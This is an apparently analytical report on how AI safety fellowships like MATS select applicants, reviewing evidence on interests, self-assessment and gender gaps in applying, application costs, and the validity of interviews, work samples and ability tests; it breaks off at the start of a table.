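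Satisfaction has the weakest connection with interest, which is surprising because people usually look for interesting work expecting to enjoy it. Hoff and colleagues reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between interest fit and job satisfaction. In Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, Hoff explains that satisfaction also depends on the organization, the supervisor, colleagues and pay. Hoff thinks interest assessments are more useful for finding work that people will do well than work that will make them happy.

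The true connection may be stronger. *Misfit matters* argues that earlier studies rarely distinguished jobs that offer too little of what a person likes from jobs that offer too much. They also rarely distinguished a match at a high level of interest from a match at a low one, so a person with no interest in science whose job involves none could count as fitting as well as an enthusiastic scientist in a laboratory. These two people plausibly differ in how much they enjoy their work.

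### Whether skill breeds interest

The findings so far are mostly correlations. Interest may lead people to develop skill, skill may make work more interesting, or both. *Interest–Ability Profiles* (Hyland, Hoff and Rounds, 2022) describes a theory in which interest and ability reinforce each other. Interest determines whether a person attempts a task, and ability determines how likely the attempt is to succeed. After several successes, the person becomes more interested and tries again, while repeated failure makes them less interested and less likely to try again. The person also gains knowledge in the process.

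To test part of this theory, Hyland and colleagues used a 1960 survey of American high school students, with an original sample of more than 375,000. They sorted the students into eight groups with similar patterns of interest and ability. Each group knew most about the subjects that matched its strongest interests and abilities, and in some subjects, groups with lower ability knew more than groups with higher ability. This is good evidence that interest matters for learning, but the students answered everything at one time, so it cannot show whether the interest or the knowledge came first.

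Attempts to produce interest by building skill have had mixed results. The psychologists Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk proposed that people need a series of successes before they become interested in an activity, so that interest lags behind confidence. *Motivational factors in makerspaces*, a study of elementary school students, notes that confidence and interest occur together in many studies, but that some interventions have raised confidence without changing interest. The lag might explain those failures if the researchers stopped measuring too early. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since one can always say the interest would have appeared later.

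*Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) compared people who think that interests are largely fixed and waiting to be found with people who think that interests develop. In the first three of its five studies, people with the fixed view were less interested in subjects outside their existing interests, both when the researchers measured participants' beliefs and when they induced one belief or the other. In the fourth study, people with the fixed view were more likely to expect that finding a passion would give them boundless motivation.

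The final study tested what happens when a new interest becomes difficult. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?*, participants who had said they were very interested in black holes read a dense article on the subject. Interest fell more among those with the fixed view, and the gap was largest among people who found the article hard to understand. In Government Executive's *‘Find Your Passion’ Is Awful Advice* (2018), O'Keefe gives the real-life example of a student who moves from lab to lab because no research topic overwhelms her with emotion when she walks in.

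These experiments show that people's beliefs about interests can affect whether they give up on a new one, but not that anyone can become interested in anything. The black-hole study measured a change over one reading session, and nobody knows whether changing the belief has lasting effects. *Fanning the Flames of Passion* links the belief that passion develops to people's intentions to cultivate it, but does not show that they succeed. Broad interests are quite stable from early adulthood on, as QIC-WD notes. Someone who has always disliked mathematics is unlikely to come to love it during a three-month fellowship, but someone who likes mathematics may well come to like a branch of interpretability that seemed dull at first.

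### The field's advice about enjoyment

Career advice in AI safety often defines personal fit as a combination of what a person is good at and what they enjoy, and the performance data support considering both. The advice sometimes adds that people are rarely good at work they don't enjoy, because success is enjoyable, but this is more doubtful. If interest and ability correlate at 0.3, about 29% of the people in the top tenth for ability will have below-median interest. Even at 0.47, the highest correlation Pässler and colleagues found in adults, the figure is about 18%. Below-median interest isn't the same as dislike, and people who have done a job for years may have come to enjoy it more than these figures suggest. Still, a program should expect quite a few able people to be lukewarm about the work.

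*How important is fitting in at work?* (80,000 Hours, 2013) was skeptical of career tests that match people to jobs using Holland's types. In a 2020 update, 80,000 Hours acknowledged newer findings of correlations between 0.2 and 0.3 for some measures of fit, but still gave the tests little weight. That seems right for someone choosing a single career based on a test result, but it is a little harsh as a judgment on interest itself, since a correlation of 0.3 is about as good as that for people's estimates of their own ability.

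Another common suggestion is to try technical research for a few months and quit if it proves boring and miserable. In one version, people start with six hours on an unsolved alignment problem and are told that the work may not be for them if those were among the worst hours of their week. Six hours is too short. Most people are still confused at that stage, and the black-hole experiment suggests that those who think of interests as fixed will mistake confusion for a lack of interest. If success comes before interest, as Bandura and Schunk proposed, beginners also haven't had a chance to become interested yet.

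Quitting makes more sense when the work is still dull after it has started to go well. Someone who has reproduced a published result, fixed the bugs and understood why it works, but still doesn't want to run the next experiment, has better evidence that the work doesn't interest them than a beginner who is still confused. Lasting boredom is a good reason even for a talented person to consider other work, because how well work fits people's interests predicts whether they stay. Someone who is miserable for months need not wait for a success before leaving.

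People who changed direction often say they learned what they liked only by doing it. One technical researcher almost turned down a job co-directing a local AI safety group and planned to return to research after a year, but came to enjoy running organizations more. Another kept doing technical work, but learned over about a year and a half of fellowships and research jobs that they burned out easily and needed a sustainable pace, freedom to choose projects, and colleagues they worked well with. These needs concern working conditions more than subject matter, which fits Hoff's explanation of satisfaction. Both researchers were glad of how things turned out, and people who regret trying something new are probably less likely to write about it.

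### What MATS learned from motivation and engagement

MATS tried to measure applicants' commitment to AI safety, but did not measure how much they enjoyed research. In the summer 2026 round, applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. Applicants also listed the kinds of AI safety programs and organizations they had been involved with, and for how long. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these answers with whether at least one stream ranked the applicant.

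| Measure | AUC, all applicants | AUC, empirical applicants in Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference order of risks | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety involvement | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Time involved in AI safety | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS concluded that the question was an effective, low-effort screen, but that most of its effect came from the earlier stages and it added little in Stage 3. The second conclusion looks too strong. The AUC fell only from 0.65 to 0.61, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the score may have been nearly as informative among the applicants whom mentors reviewed as in the whole pool.

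It is less clear what the score measures, because an applicant who has read the field's standard introductions will know which risks its researchers consider most serious, even if the applicant doesn't care about those risks. A thoughtful applicant with an unusual view will score badly. Applicants could also game the question easily if the reference order leaked, and a language model could probably guess much of that order already.

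The count of involvements was almost useless. MATS suggests this is because the count treats people with one substantial experience like people with several superficial ones, and recommends asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. The time measure has a similar flaw, since three years of occasional reading count for more than one year of full-time research. It also covers only the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer.

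These figures all concern selection, so they may show only that mentors prefer applicants who share their priorities. Fellows' later work would provide better evidence, but little such evidence exists. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested reviewers' scores for AI safety motivation, among other predictors, in two earlier cohorts and found that no feature was consistently a strong predictor. Any link with motivation would be hard to interpret anyway, because alignment with the program's mission was one of the four things mentors rated.

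### How much weight to give interest

In admissions, interest deserves a small weight at most. Suppose a work test has a validity of r₁, an interest measure has a validity of r₂, and the two have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. The validity R of the best combination of the two is given by

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If a work test has a validity of 0.3 and correlates 0.25 with interest, adding an interest score with a validity of 0.16 raises the combined validity only to 0.31. Adding a good measure of fit, with a validity of 0.32, would raise it to 0.39. That gain would be worthwhile, but an application form is unlikely to produce it, because applicants differ little in interest and may exaggerate it. Work they chose to do, such as a replication finished in their spare time, is harder to fake than a written statement of interest, although counting it favors people who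 have spare time.

A program may also reasonably screen for motivation because it cares what fellows do with their skills afterward. MATS wants fellows who are working on AI safety for the right reasons, and someone who learns to do research on a fellowship can use that skill to make AI systems more powerful instead of safer. A program that screens for this reason should check whether its motivation scores predict the jobs fellows later take, and should keep those scores separate from its estimates of aptitude.

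Interest should count most in routing. Edward Strong, a pioneer of interest measurement, compared a person to a motorboat, with ability as the motor and interest as the rudder, a comparison Pässler and colleagues repeat. When a program advises someone who could plausibly do either technical research or policy work, it compares that person's interests with one another, which is closer to measuring fit than enthusiasm. The person also has less reason to exaggerate if their answer cannot lose them a place. Once they have done some of both kinds of work, the program should ask which tasks they would choose to do again.

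A lack of passion is a poor reason not to apply, because people may never have had the chance to become interested. A program can tell potential applicants that it does not expect them to have a passion for the work already.

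## Who applies and who holds back

Programs can't select able people who don't apply because they wrongly think they aren't good enough. Programs could lose many such people because self-evaluations are so inaccurate. Suppose people apply only if they rate themselves in the upper half of a group, and these ratings correlate 0.3 with aptitude. If both are normally distributed, about a quarter of the most able 5% won't apply. If the correlation is 0.2, which is a reasonable guess for research, about a third won't.

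Capable people can hold back from applying because they underrate themselves or because they overestimate what the program requires. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) treats these as separate errors. In its model, a person's expected chance of success depends on the gap between the ability they think they have and the ability they think the position requires. A program may find it hard to change people's opinions of themselves, but it can tell them what it requires.

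### Encouragement in one hiring round

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) hired five generalist research analysts from a recruiting round it announced in February 2018. Staff promoted the jobs through a podcast, social media, emails to university departments and personal messages to promising people. Muehlhauser later estimated, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, how many of the strongest applicants plausibly would not have applied without the organization's encouragement.

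| Group | People | Plausibly would not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 | 26% (about 15 people) |
| Invited to a trial | 17 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | 3 |

These figures are one staff member's judgment, and "plausibly" meant a chance of at least 25%. If the chance was exactly 25% for each of these people, Open Philanthropy would on average have lost about four of the 58 best performers and fewer than one of the five hires without encouragement. If the chance was close to 100%, it would have lost about 15 of the best performers and three of the hires. Even the smaller losses would justify spending a few hours on emails encouraging people to apply.

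The share rises from each group to the next, but this doesn't show that people who need encouragement are better. Staff presumably encouraged people they already thought highly of, and five hires is a very small number. Muehlhauser also doesn't say how many of the people staff encouraged did badly or never applied, so we can't tell from the figures how often encouragement leads to a good hire.

Encouragement mostly reached people who were already close to the organization. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard of the job through multiple sources in the organization's networks, and none came from cold outreach. Staff made a particular effort to contact people from underrepresented backgrounds, but the applicant pool was still less diverse than they wanted.

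Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, although the process included three work tests and a three-month trial. Muehlhauser suggests that the organization may therefore have lost fewer good candidates to the demanding process than it had feared. This applies only to people who had already applied, because the figure excludes anyone who read the description and decided not to apply.

### Gender and the decision to apply

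Most experiments on who holds back compare men and women. Exley and Kessler (2019), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, gave online workers 20 questions from a US military aptitude test. The workers then rated their agreement with "I performed well on the test" from 0 to 100, knowing that an employer might use such an answer to decide whether to hire them and what to pay. Men gave themselves 61 on average and women 46, although both groups averaged 10 out of 20 on the test.

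Women were also less confident about how many questions they had answered correctly, but this does not explain the gap. It was just as large after the workers learned their exact score and rank, and about as large when no employer would see the answer. In the published version, Exley and Kessler (2022) added more than 10,000 schoolchildren and found the gap as early as sixth grade, but found none on a task that people associate more with women. A form that asks applicants to describe how good they are at mathematics will therefore probably make women look weaker than equally able men, a problem the form can avoid by asking for their scores instead.

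Coffman and colleagues used real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website, to study how people decide whether to apply. They invited 1,083 freelancers who had displayed a score on a management or analytical test to apply for one of two one-hour jobs, an intermediate job paying $70 or an expert job paying $150. Everyone read that the expert job required expertise shown by education, experience and test scores. Some also read that the employer expected most successful applicants to score above a stated level, while others read that it invited people with such a score to apply. Just under a quarter of the freelancers reached that level.

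With the vague description, 6% of the qualified women applied for the expert job, compared with 22% of the qualified men, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024). With the invitation, 29% of the qualified women applied, while the men's rate hardly changed. However, each group had only about 33 qualified women, so the number who applied rose from about two to about ten. The statement about successful applicants had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

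Two larger experiments also tested a stated level. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could apply for a "promotion" to better-paid questions. In the other, workers on a similar site, Prolific, took a test of science, mathematics and mechanical comprehension and then chose between an ordinary and an advanced job.

| Experiment | Participants | Qualified women applying | Qualified men applying |
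|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | 1,083 | 6%, rising to 29% with an invitation | About 20% throughout |
| Mechanical Turk | 1,502 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Prolific | 2,243 | 42%, rising to as much as 62% | 56%, and higher with a stated level |

The Prolific result deserves the most weight. *Whether to Apply* (2021), the study's public registration, lists at least 142 people for each combination of gender, qualification and wording, so a 20-point rise is unlikely to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, stating the level made qualified women more optimistic about their chances but no more likely to apply. Coffman and colleagues point out that many of these workers disliked having their pay depend on someone else's decision, which might matter less to job seekers.

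In the Mechanical Turk data, women put their chance of promotion 7 percentage points lower than men with the same score did. Adjusting for what people thought they had scored reduced the gap only to 6 points, which Coffman and colleagues take to mean that women expected the bar for promotion to be higher than men did. Adjusting for how people thought they ranked reduced it to 3 points, so much of the gap may come from how women think they compare with others.

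In *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) showed 10,468 people an advertisement for an imaginary job and asked about 70 kinds of relevant experience. Men were willing to apply when they had about 52% of the relevant experience and women when they had about 56%. The difference appeared only among people in the less qualified half. The paper traces the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements, and women only when they meet 100%, to an internal Hewlett-Packard report with no figures to support it.

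The Upwork and Prolific experiments suggest that programs are missing strong women, whereas the previous finding alone would imply only that they receive extra applications from weaker men. The experiments are a better model for a technical fellowship because people made real decisions and a test score determined who was qualified. Neither kind of study is about AI safety, and the gap may be smaller for policy roles if applicants associate those roles less with men.

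There is much less evidence about other groups. *Thank you for your time* reports a 2023 survey of 91 people looking for jobs in effective altruism, a movement that includes many AI safety organizations, and interviews with 19 of them. Respondents mentioned low confidence or similar psychological problems 15 times, and immigration problems or perceived discrimination against people from their region 11 times. Some interviewees believed that employers wanted a degree from a famous university, and some could not afford to take time off for work tests. The survey did not compare equally able people from different backgrounds, so it can suggest why people hold back but not how many do.

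### The argument over long odds

Someone with an accurate view of their own ability may still wonder whether to apply to a fellowship that accepts one person in twenty. The usual answer is an expected-value calculation. If a rejection leaves people where they started, applying is worthwhile when

chance of an offer × gain from the place > cost of applying

The gain is how much more the person values the fellowship than what they would otherwise do, counting how much they care about helping to make AI safe.

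The time an application takes varies a good deal between programs. yeedrag, a pseudonymous blogger who applied to seven AI safety programs in 2025, spent 22 hours on MATS, 17.5 on the Astra fellowship and 3.5 on the ERA fellowship. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour and a place at $10,000 more than their alternative, the 3.5-hour application is worthwhile if the chance of an offer is above about 1%, and the 22-hour application if it is above 6.6%. This calculation overstates the cost of a long process, because people who drop out early never do the later work. Applicants can repeat it at each stage, when they know how much work remains and their chance of an offer is higher.

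In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash argue that people often spend as long deciding whether to apply as they would spend on the first form, typically 30 to 120 minutes. They suggest about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and five for someone who isn't. Michael applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs that hadn't looked like a good fit. A commenter who has led many hiring rounds writes that successful applicants are often surprised to have got so far and applied only because a friend urged them to.

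*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a pseudonymous account of twenty unsuccessful applications. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students. The applications took the equivalent of seven to eight weeks of full-time work, with single applications taking up to 50 hours, and only four of the processes paid for any of that time. After so many rejections, the writer felt that the movement needed capable people and had decided the writer wasn't one of them.

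*Thank you for your time* reports a survey of job seekers in which 89% of the 84 people who said how they felt about their search mentioned stress, frustration, hopelessness or something similar. People who had found a job quickly were probably less likely to be in the groups where the survey circulated, so this is not the rate among all applicants.

The effect of a low acceptance rate depends on how the chances are spread across applicants. If everyone had an independent 5% chance with each application, 64% of people would get at least one offer from 20 applications. If instead a quarter of applicants had a 20% chance each time and the rest had none, the average would still be 5%, but nearly everyone in the stronger quarter would get an offer and the other three-quarters would apply 20 times for nothing. The real spread is probably somewhere in between, since programs look for similar things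 but judge them imperfectly. Advice to keep applying is therefore excellent for some people and bad for others, and people can't easily tell which group they are in.

Programs also have an incentive to encourage too many applications. Michael and Akash guess that employers would welcome applicants with as little as a 2% chance of being a great fit, because assessing a two-hour work test takes only about ten minutes, a twelfth of the time the applicant spends on it. A commenter on *Struggling to transition into an EA-aligned job* complains that organizations promote their jobs heavily to find the very best person, so they keep encouraging talented people and then rejecting them. Both sides have a point, and the best answer to the complaint is to make applications shorter, because twenty rejections are easier to shrug off when each application took an hour instead of a week.

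### What a program can do

Personal invitations take little effort, and Muehlhauser's figures suggest that they sometimes bring in people who get hired. But they are also likely to favor people the staff already know. A program can reduce this bias by choosing invitees from records of work, such as the best exercises in an online course, instead of asking staff for names. The program should tell invitees why they were chosen and roughly how likely invited applicants are to get a place, so that the invitation does not sound like a promise.

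Stating the bar has the best experimental support, provided it is stated concretely. MATS urges people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion, which may reassure them but doesn't tell them which shortfalls matter. Nicks and colleagues replaced phrases such as "good leadership skills" with longer descriptions of experience, but readers found these no clearer and were less willing to apply. In the successful experiments, people saw a number that they could compare with their own.

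Some applicants already look for such numbers. yeedrag writes that the average MATS applicant scored 540 out of 600 on a coding test, that people with 480 or 500 had got in, and that most people with perfect scores had not. A program could publish recent fellows' range of scores and how many of them had a research degree or a published paper. It should not announce a test cutoff unless it has reason to trust the test, because a stated level also deters people from applying. On Upwork, the invitation reduced applications from women below the level by about 9 percentage points.

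Where no single score matters, Nicks and colleagues suggest asking readers to consider each requirement separately and telling them how many they can miss. In their experiment, women rated themselves higher than men on the individual requirements but lower on the job as a whole. Nobody has shown that this prompt works. Emphasizing learning in the advertisement may also help. Stanford's *Diversity and Inclusion* describes research in which women wanted to be better prepared than men before applying to some jobs, but not when the advertisement emphasized learning.

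Programs don't need to hide how many people apply. *How to increase the number of female applicants* describes a large experiment on a job website. Showing people the number of applicants made them 3.5% more likely to finish an application, and the effect was larger for women. It is unclear whether this holds when thousands of applicants compete for a hundred places.

A short self-test lets people check their ability in private. The closest evidence, from the Upwork and Prolific experiments, suggests that a score alone isn't enough. Participants in both already had a score, yet qualified women still held back when the description was vague. A self-test should therefore come with a comparison, such as the scores of last year's fellows on the same problems. Half an hour of debugging or summarizing a draft regulation would also give people a small sample of the work.

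The case for a short first stage rests more on arithmetic and applicants' accounts than on experiments. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10% pass the first stage. A one-hour form followed by a five-hour test for those who pass takes applicants 1,500 hours in total, while giving everyone both takes 6,000. *On failing to get EA jobs*, by a rejected applicant, recommends making each stage longer than the last to save applicants' time. The questions can also put people off. One commenter on Michael and Akash's post expected to skip some applications because they included a question about how to spend $10 million to improve the long-term future.

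Programs can also share materials. yeedrag used the same references and coding score for MATS and Astra, and reused polished answers from the MATS form elsewhere. Open Philanthropy offered payment for longer tests, which helps people who can't afford to work for free. A short form will probably attract more applicants, but the program must then reject most of them based on very little information, so the form's questions matter a great deal.

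## Choosing a screen: what predicts later performance

A program with 2,000 applicants and about 120 places has to reject most people based on a form, a test or a short conversation. Psychologists have compared such screens for about a century, usually by checking people's scores against their supervisors' ratings of their work. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary jobs, so it can suggest which screens to try first, but each program has to check whether they work on its own applicants.

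### The main screens compared

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research, was the standard reference for two decades. Sackett and three colleagues recalculated the figures in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. In the table, a screen's validity falls below the low end in about a tenth of settings.

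| Screen | What it involves | 1998 | 2022 | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Everyone answers the same questions, and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | Questions about the content of the work | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | Questions about past experiences, weighted by how well each answer predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
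| Work sample | A piece of the actual job | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | Verbal, numerical and spatial problems | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Interests | A questionnaire about preferred activities | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | A personality questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | A conversation that the interviewer improvises | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
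| Job experience | Number of years | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The four best screens are all specific to the job. Years of experience barely predict performance, so a long résumé should count for little. Interests rose in the ranking because the new figure measures how well a person's interests match the job, according to SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists.

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues think that part of this variation comes from how carefully employers design their screens, and that a cautious employer might prefer biodata because the low end of its validity range is higher. Few fellowships could use biodata, because choosing the weights requires performance data on many people.

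The average for interviews may also be too high. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025) pooled the evidence again in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), they found that interviews account for 9% of the variation in performance, or a correlation of 0.30. That figure seems to cover structured and unstructured interviews together and falls between the two 2022 estimates.

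### Why the estimates fell

Most of the drop comes from the correction for range restriction. Suppose an employer tests its current engineers and finds a correlation of 0.25 between their scores and their supervisors' ratings. The correlation among applicants would probably be higher.

First, supervisors rate imperfectly. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability here is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. If the reliability is 0.60, the correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

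Second, the engineers may differ less from one another than the applicants do. If U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, the simplest correction is

corrected r = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the 0.32 becomes 0.46.

The weak point is the estimate of U. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, which studies of current employees seldom have. Studies that follow applicants have them, but in many of these the employer used the test to decide whom to hire, so most low scorers weren't hired. Earlier reviews applied the average U from the studies that followed applicants to all the others. In the example, this method would have given 0.46 when the right answer was close to 0.32.

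Hiring on something other than the test narrows the spread of test scores much less than hiring on the test itself. Assuming normal distributions, if an employer takes the top 10% of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of the test scores shrinks by about 11%, compared with about 59% if it takes the top 10% on the test. Sackett and colleagues argue that different kinds of screen rarely correlate above 0.5 with each other, so they made no correction for this narrowing where they had no good estimate of U.

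Newer data also contributed to the lower figure for work samples. The old figure of 0.54 came from a 1984 review. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) re-examined that literature, found problems with the older studies and arrived at 0.33.

### The critics' replies

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They say that employees' scores are typically spread about 0.7 times as widely as applicants' on ability tests and about 0.9 times as widely on personality tests, so a blanket policy of not correcting puts ability tests at a disadvantage. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national data on applicants, then reduce it somewhat because people who apply for the same job resemble one another.

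They also quote a 1984 review as finding that studies of employees and applicants give roughly equal correlations, which would suggest similar restriction in both. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) points out that the rest of the quoted sentence reports lower correlations when the employer used the test to hire. For ability tests, the review found correlations of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 when it did. This supports Sackett's side, though the differences are modest.

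The argument over ability tests depends heavily on one large set of studies by the US Employment Service. The original analysis estimated that applicants' scores were spread 50% more widely than employees'. Sackett and colleagues applied a similar method to a newer set of about 38,000 people and got 6%. For the older studies, they now calculate that employees' scores were spread 0.86 times as widely as applicants'. Using that ratio in the formula above would raise the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.31 to about 0.35, and using the critics' ratio of 0.7 would raise it to about 0.42. Some critics use a more elaborate formula that can give a larger correction. The 2022 estimate for ability is therefore probably somewhat low, but returning to 0.51 would require assumptions that the newer data don't support.

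Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, raise two further objections to the 2022 ranking. It compares some figures corrected for range restriction with others that aren't, and it compares methods, such as interviews, with traits, such as ability. The second objection matters for designing a screen because an interview can measure research knowledge, persuasiveness or charm, depending on the questions. A program therefore can't assume that its own interview will have a validity of 0.42. *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) disputes both objections, and the debate continues. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) also published a joint defence of ability testing in hiring and admissions.

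Newer studies give a lower figure for ability than either side's reading of the old ones. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a validity of 0.22 after corrections. Sackett co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Critics suspected that many of the studies came from researchers promoting a new test, who would benefit if ability predicted performance poorly. In a preliminary check, Sackett and colleagues found no difference in ability's validity between studies where a new test improved prediction and studies where it didn't. One possible explanation for the decline is that jobs now involve more teamwork and less manufacturing.

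Ability may matter more in a fellowship than 0.22 suggests, because fellows spend much of their time learning, and ability has long been a strong predictor of performance in training. But nobody has yet recalculated the training figures in the same way, and most applicants have attended selective universities, so they vary less in ability than the general workforce.

Flaws in performance ratings also affect all these validities. Ozkum, in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?*, cites an analysis in which differences between the people rated account for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and differences between raters account for just as much. On this basis, *Selection tests work better than we think they do* divides the 16% of variation that eight common tests explain by the roughly 25% that belongs to the person rated, and concludes that the tests explain 66%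 of what they could. Ozkum objects that the division is valid only if the tests explain none of the other variation. For example, a likable applicant may charm both the interviewer and the supervisor, which makes the interview appear to predict performance. In Ozkum's simulation, the tests explained only about 10% of the variation that belonged to the person, but this result depends on how he built the data, so the true figure is unknown.

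### Why work samples predict, and whom they favor

A work sample can predict performance without any theory of which traits make someone good at a job. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Wernimont and Campbell, who distinguished tests that are signs of a trait from tests that are samples of the job. A logic puzzle is a sign, so it helps predict research performance only if logical ability matters for research. Asking an applicant to find out why a training run failed is a sample, and the task probably requires much of whatever mix of knowledge, patience and care the job does.

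But a work sample measures only what people can do now. Schmidt and Hunter limited their figure to applicants who already knew the job, and Sackett and colleagues say that neither work samples nor job knowledge tests generally suit jobs that people learn after being hired. Suppose one applicant has programmed for five years, another has programmed for six months, and both get the same score on a debugging task. The second applicant probably has more aptitude, but the score alone can't show it.

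Whether differences in practice matter depends on how long the program waits before measuring performance. Suppose a test would have a validity of 0.33 if everyone had practiced equally, but differences in practice account for half of the variation in scores. If those differences no longer affect performance by the time the program measures it, the validity falls to 0.33/√2, or about 0.23. Three months is probably too short for their effect to disappear. A fellow who arrives as a good programmer will get more done in a summer, so a fellowship that wants output that summer should care about present skill. A funder paying for a two-year master's degree should care much more about how fast people learn. It could ask applicants how much they have practiced and compare people with similar histories, or teach them something unfamiliar and test them on it.

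A test of a few hours also shows what people can do when they are trying hard. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance and contrast it with typical performance, which depends more on sustained effort. Research depends on typical performance because it takes months, and much of that time goes to experiments that don't work. A short test gives little sign of how someone will work two months in.

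### Evidence from research careers

The admissions tests that universities give would-be researchers predict grades and professors' opinions much better than research output. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled studies of more than 80,000 graduate students. Scores on the exam's subject tests, which measure knowledge of a field, had a correlation of about 0.5 with faculty ratings but only about 0.2 with research productivity. The general verbal and quantitative tests had a correlation of about 0.1 with productivity, so knowledge of the field again predicted it better than general ability did.

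A program that cares about future research should therefore be wary of screens that have only been shown to predict grades. *Evaluating the Influence of MCAT Scores on Medical Student Selection and Performance* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 349 students admitted to a medical school in Lebanon, one that included the standard entrance exam and one that used only college grades and interviews. The two scores predicted medical school grades about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, but for practical clinical skills the correlation was 0.37 with the exam and 0.48 without it. The school had already used the exam to choose these students, so range restriction makes the exam look worse than it is. Even so, a screen that takes applicants months to prepare for should improve predictions more than this.

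References and earlier research experience have had mixed results as predictors. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied 280 doctoral students at the University of North Carolina. Referees' ratings predicted how much the students published, but test scores, grades, the amount of previous research experience and faculty interview ratings did not. Range restriction is a problem here too, because hardly anyone enters such a program without research experience. Among bootcamp applicants, the difference between some experience and none could still be informative. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones found that recommendation letters added only a little to test scores and grades, mainly in predicting who would finish a degree.

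Referees have watched the applicant work for months, longer than any test lasts, but they have little reason to be frank in an open letter. A form that asks referees how many other students they have supervised, and how the applicant compares with them, is closer to what worked in North Carolina.

Mathematics olympiads provide the best evidence on exceptional early talent. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point on the 42-point exam was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Ten more points would correspond to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations, even though every competitor was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. But competitors from low-income countries published about a third less than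 those from rich countries with the same score. Output depends on opportunity as well as talent, so a program that selects on publications will miss able people who never had a supervisor or a research job.

The most recent large review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. It combined data on top performers in science, music, chess and sport, and found that the best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In chess, nearly 90% of the world's top ten youth players and later top ten adults were different individuals. Many of the best adults had progressed more slowly than their peers early on.

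Both findings can be true because so few people reach the top. Suppose there are 10,000 serious junior chess players, and one of the top ten juniors becomes a top-ten adult. The other nine adult places go to people from the remaining 9,990. A top junior is then about 110 times as likely as any other junior to reach the adult top ten (10% versus 0.09%), even though 90% of the top adults were not top juniors. Similarly, an olympiad medal is good evidence in an applicant's favor, but lacking one is hardly evidence against them. A program can give credit for medals and early papers, but it would lose most of its best people if it required them.

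### How much a screen gains

A simple formula converts validity into better performance. If test scores and performance are both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the relationship between them is a straight line, the expected performance of someone with score X is r·X. Averaging over the people admitted gives

average gain = validity × average standardized score of those admitted

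If applicants' scores are normally distributed and a program admits the top share p, the average score of those admitted is φ(c)/p standard deviations above the applicant mean, where c is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. At MATS's selection ratio of 5.7%, the cutoff is 1.58 and the average is about 2.0.

| Screen | Validity | Gain, in standard deviations | Gain at the low end |
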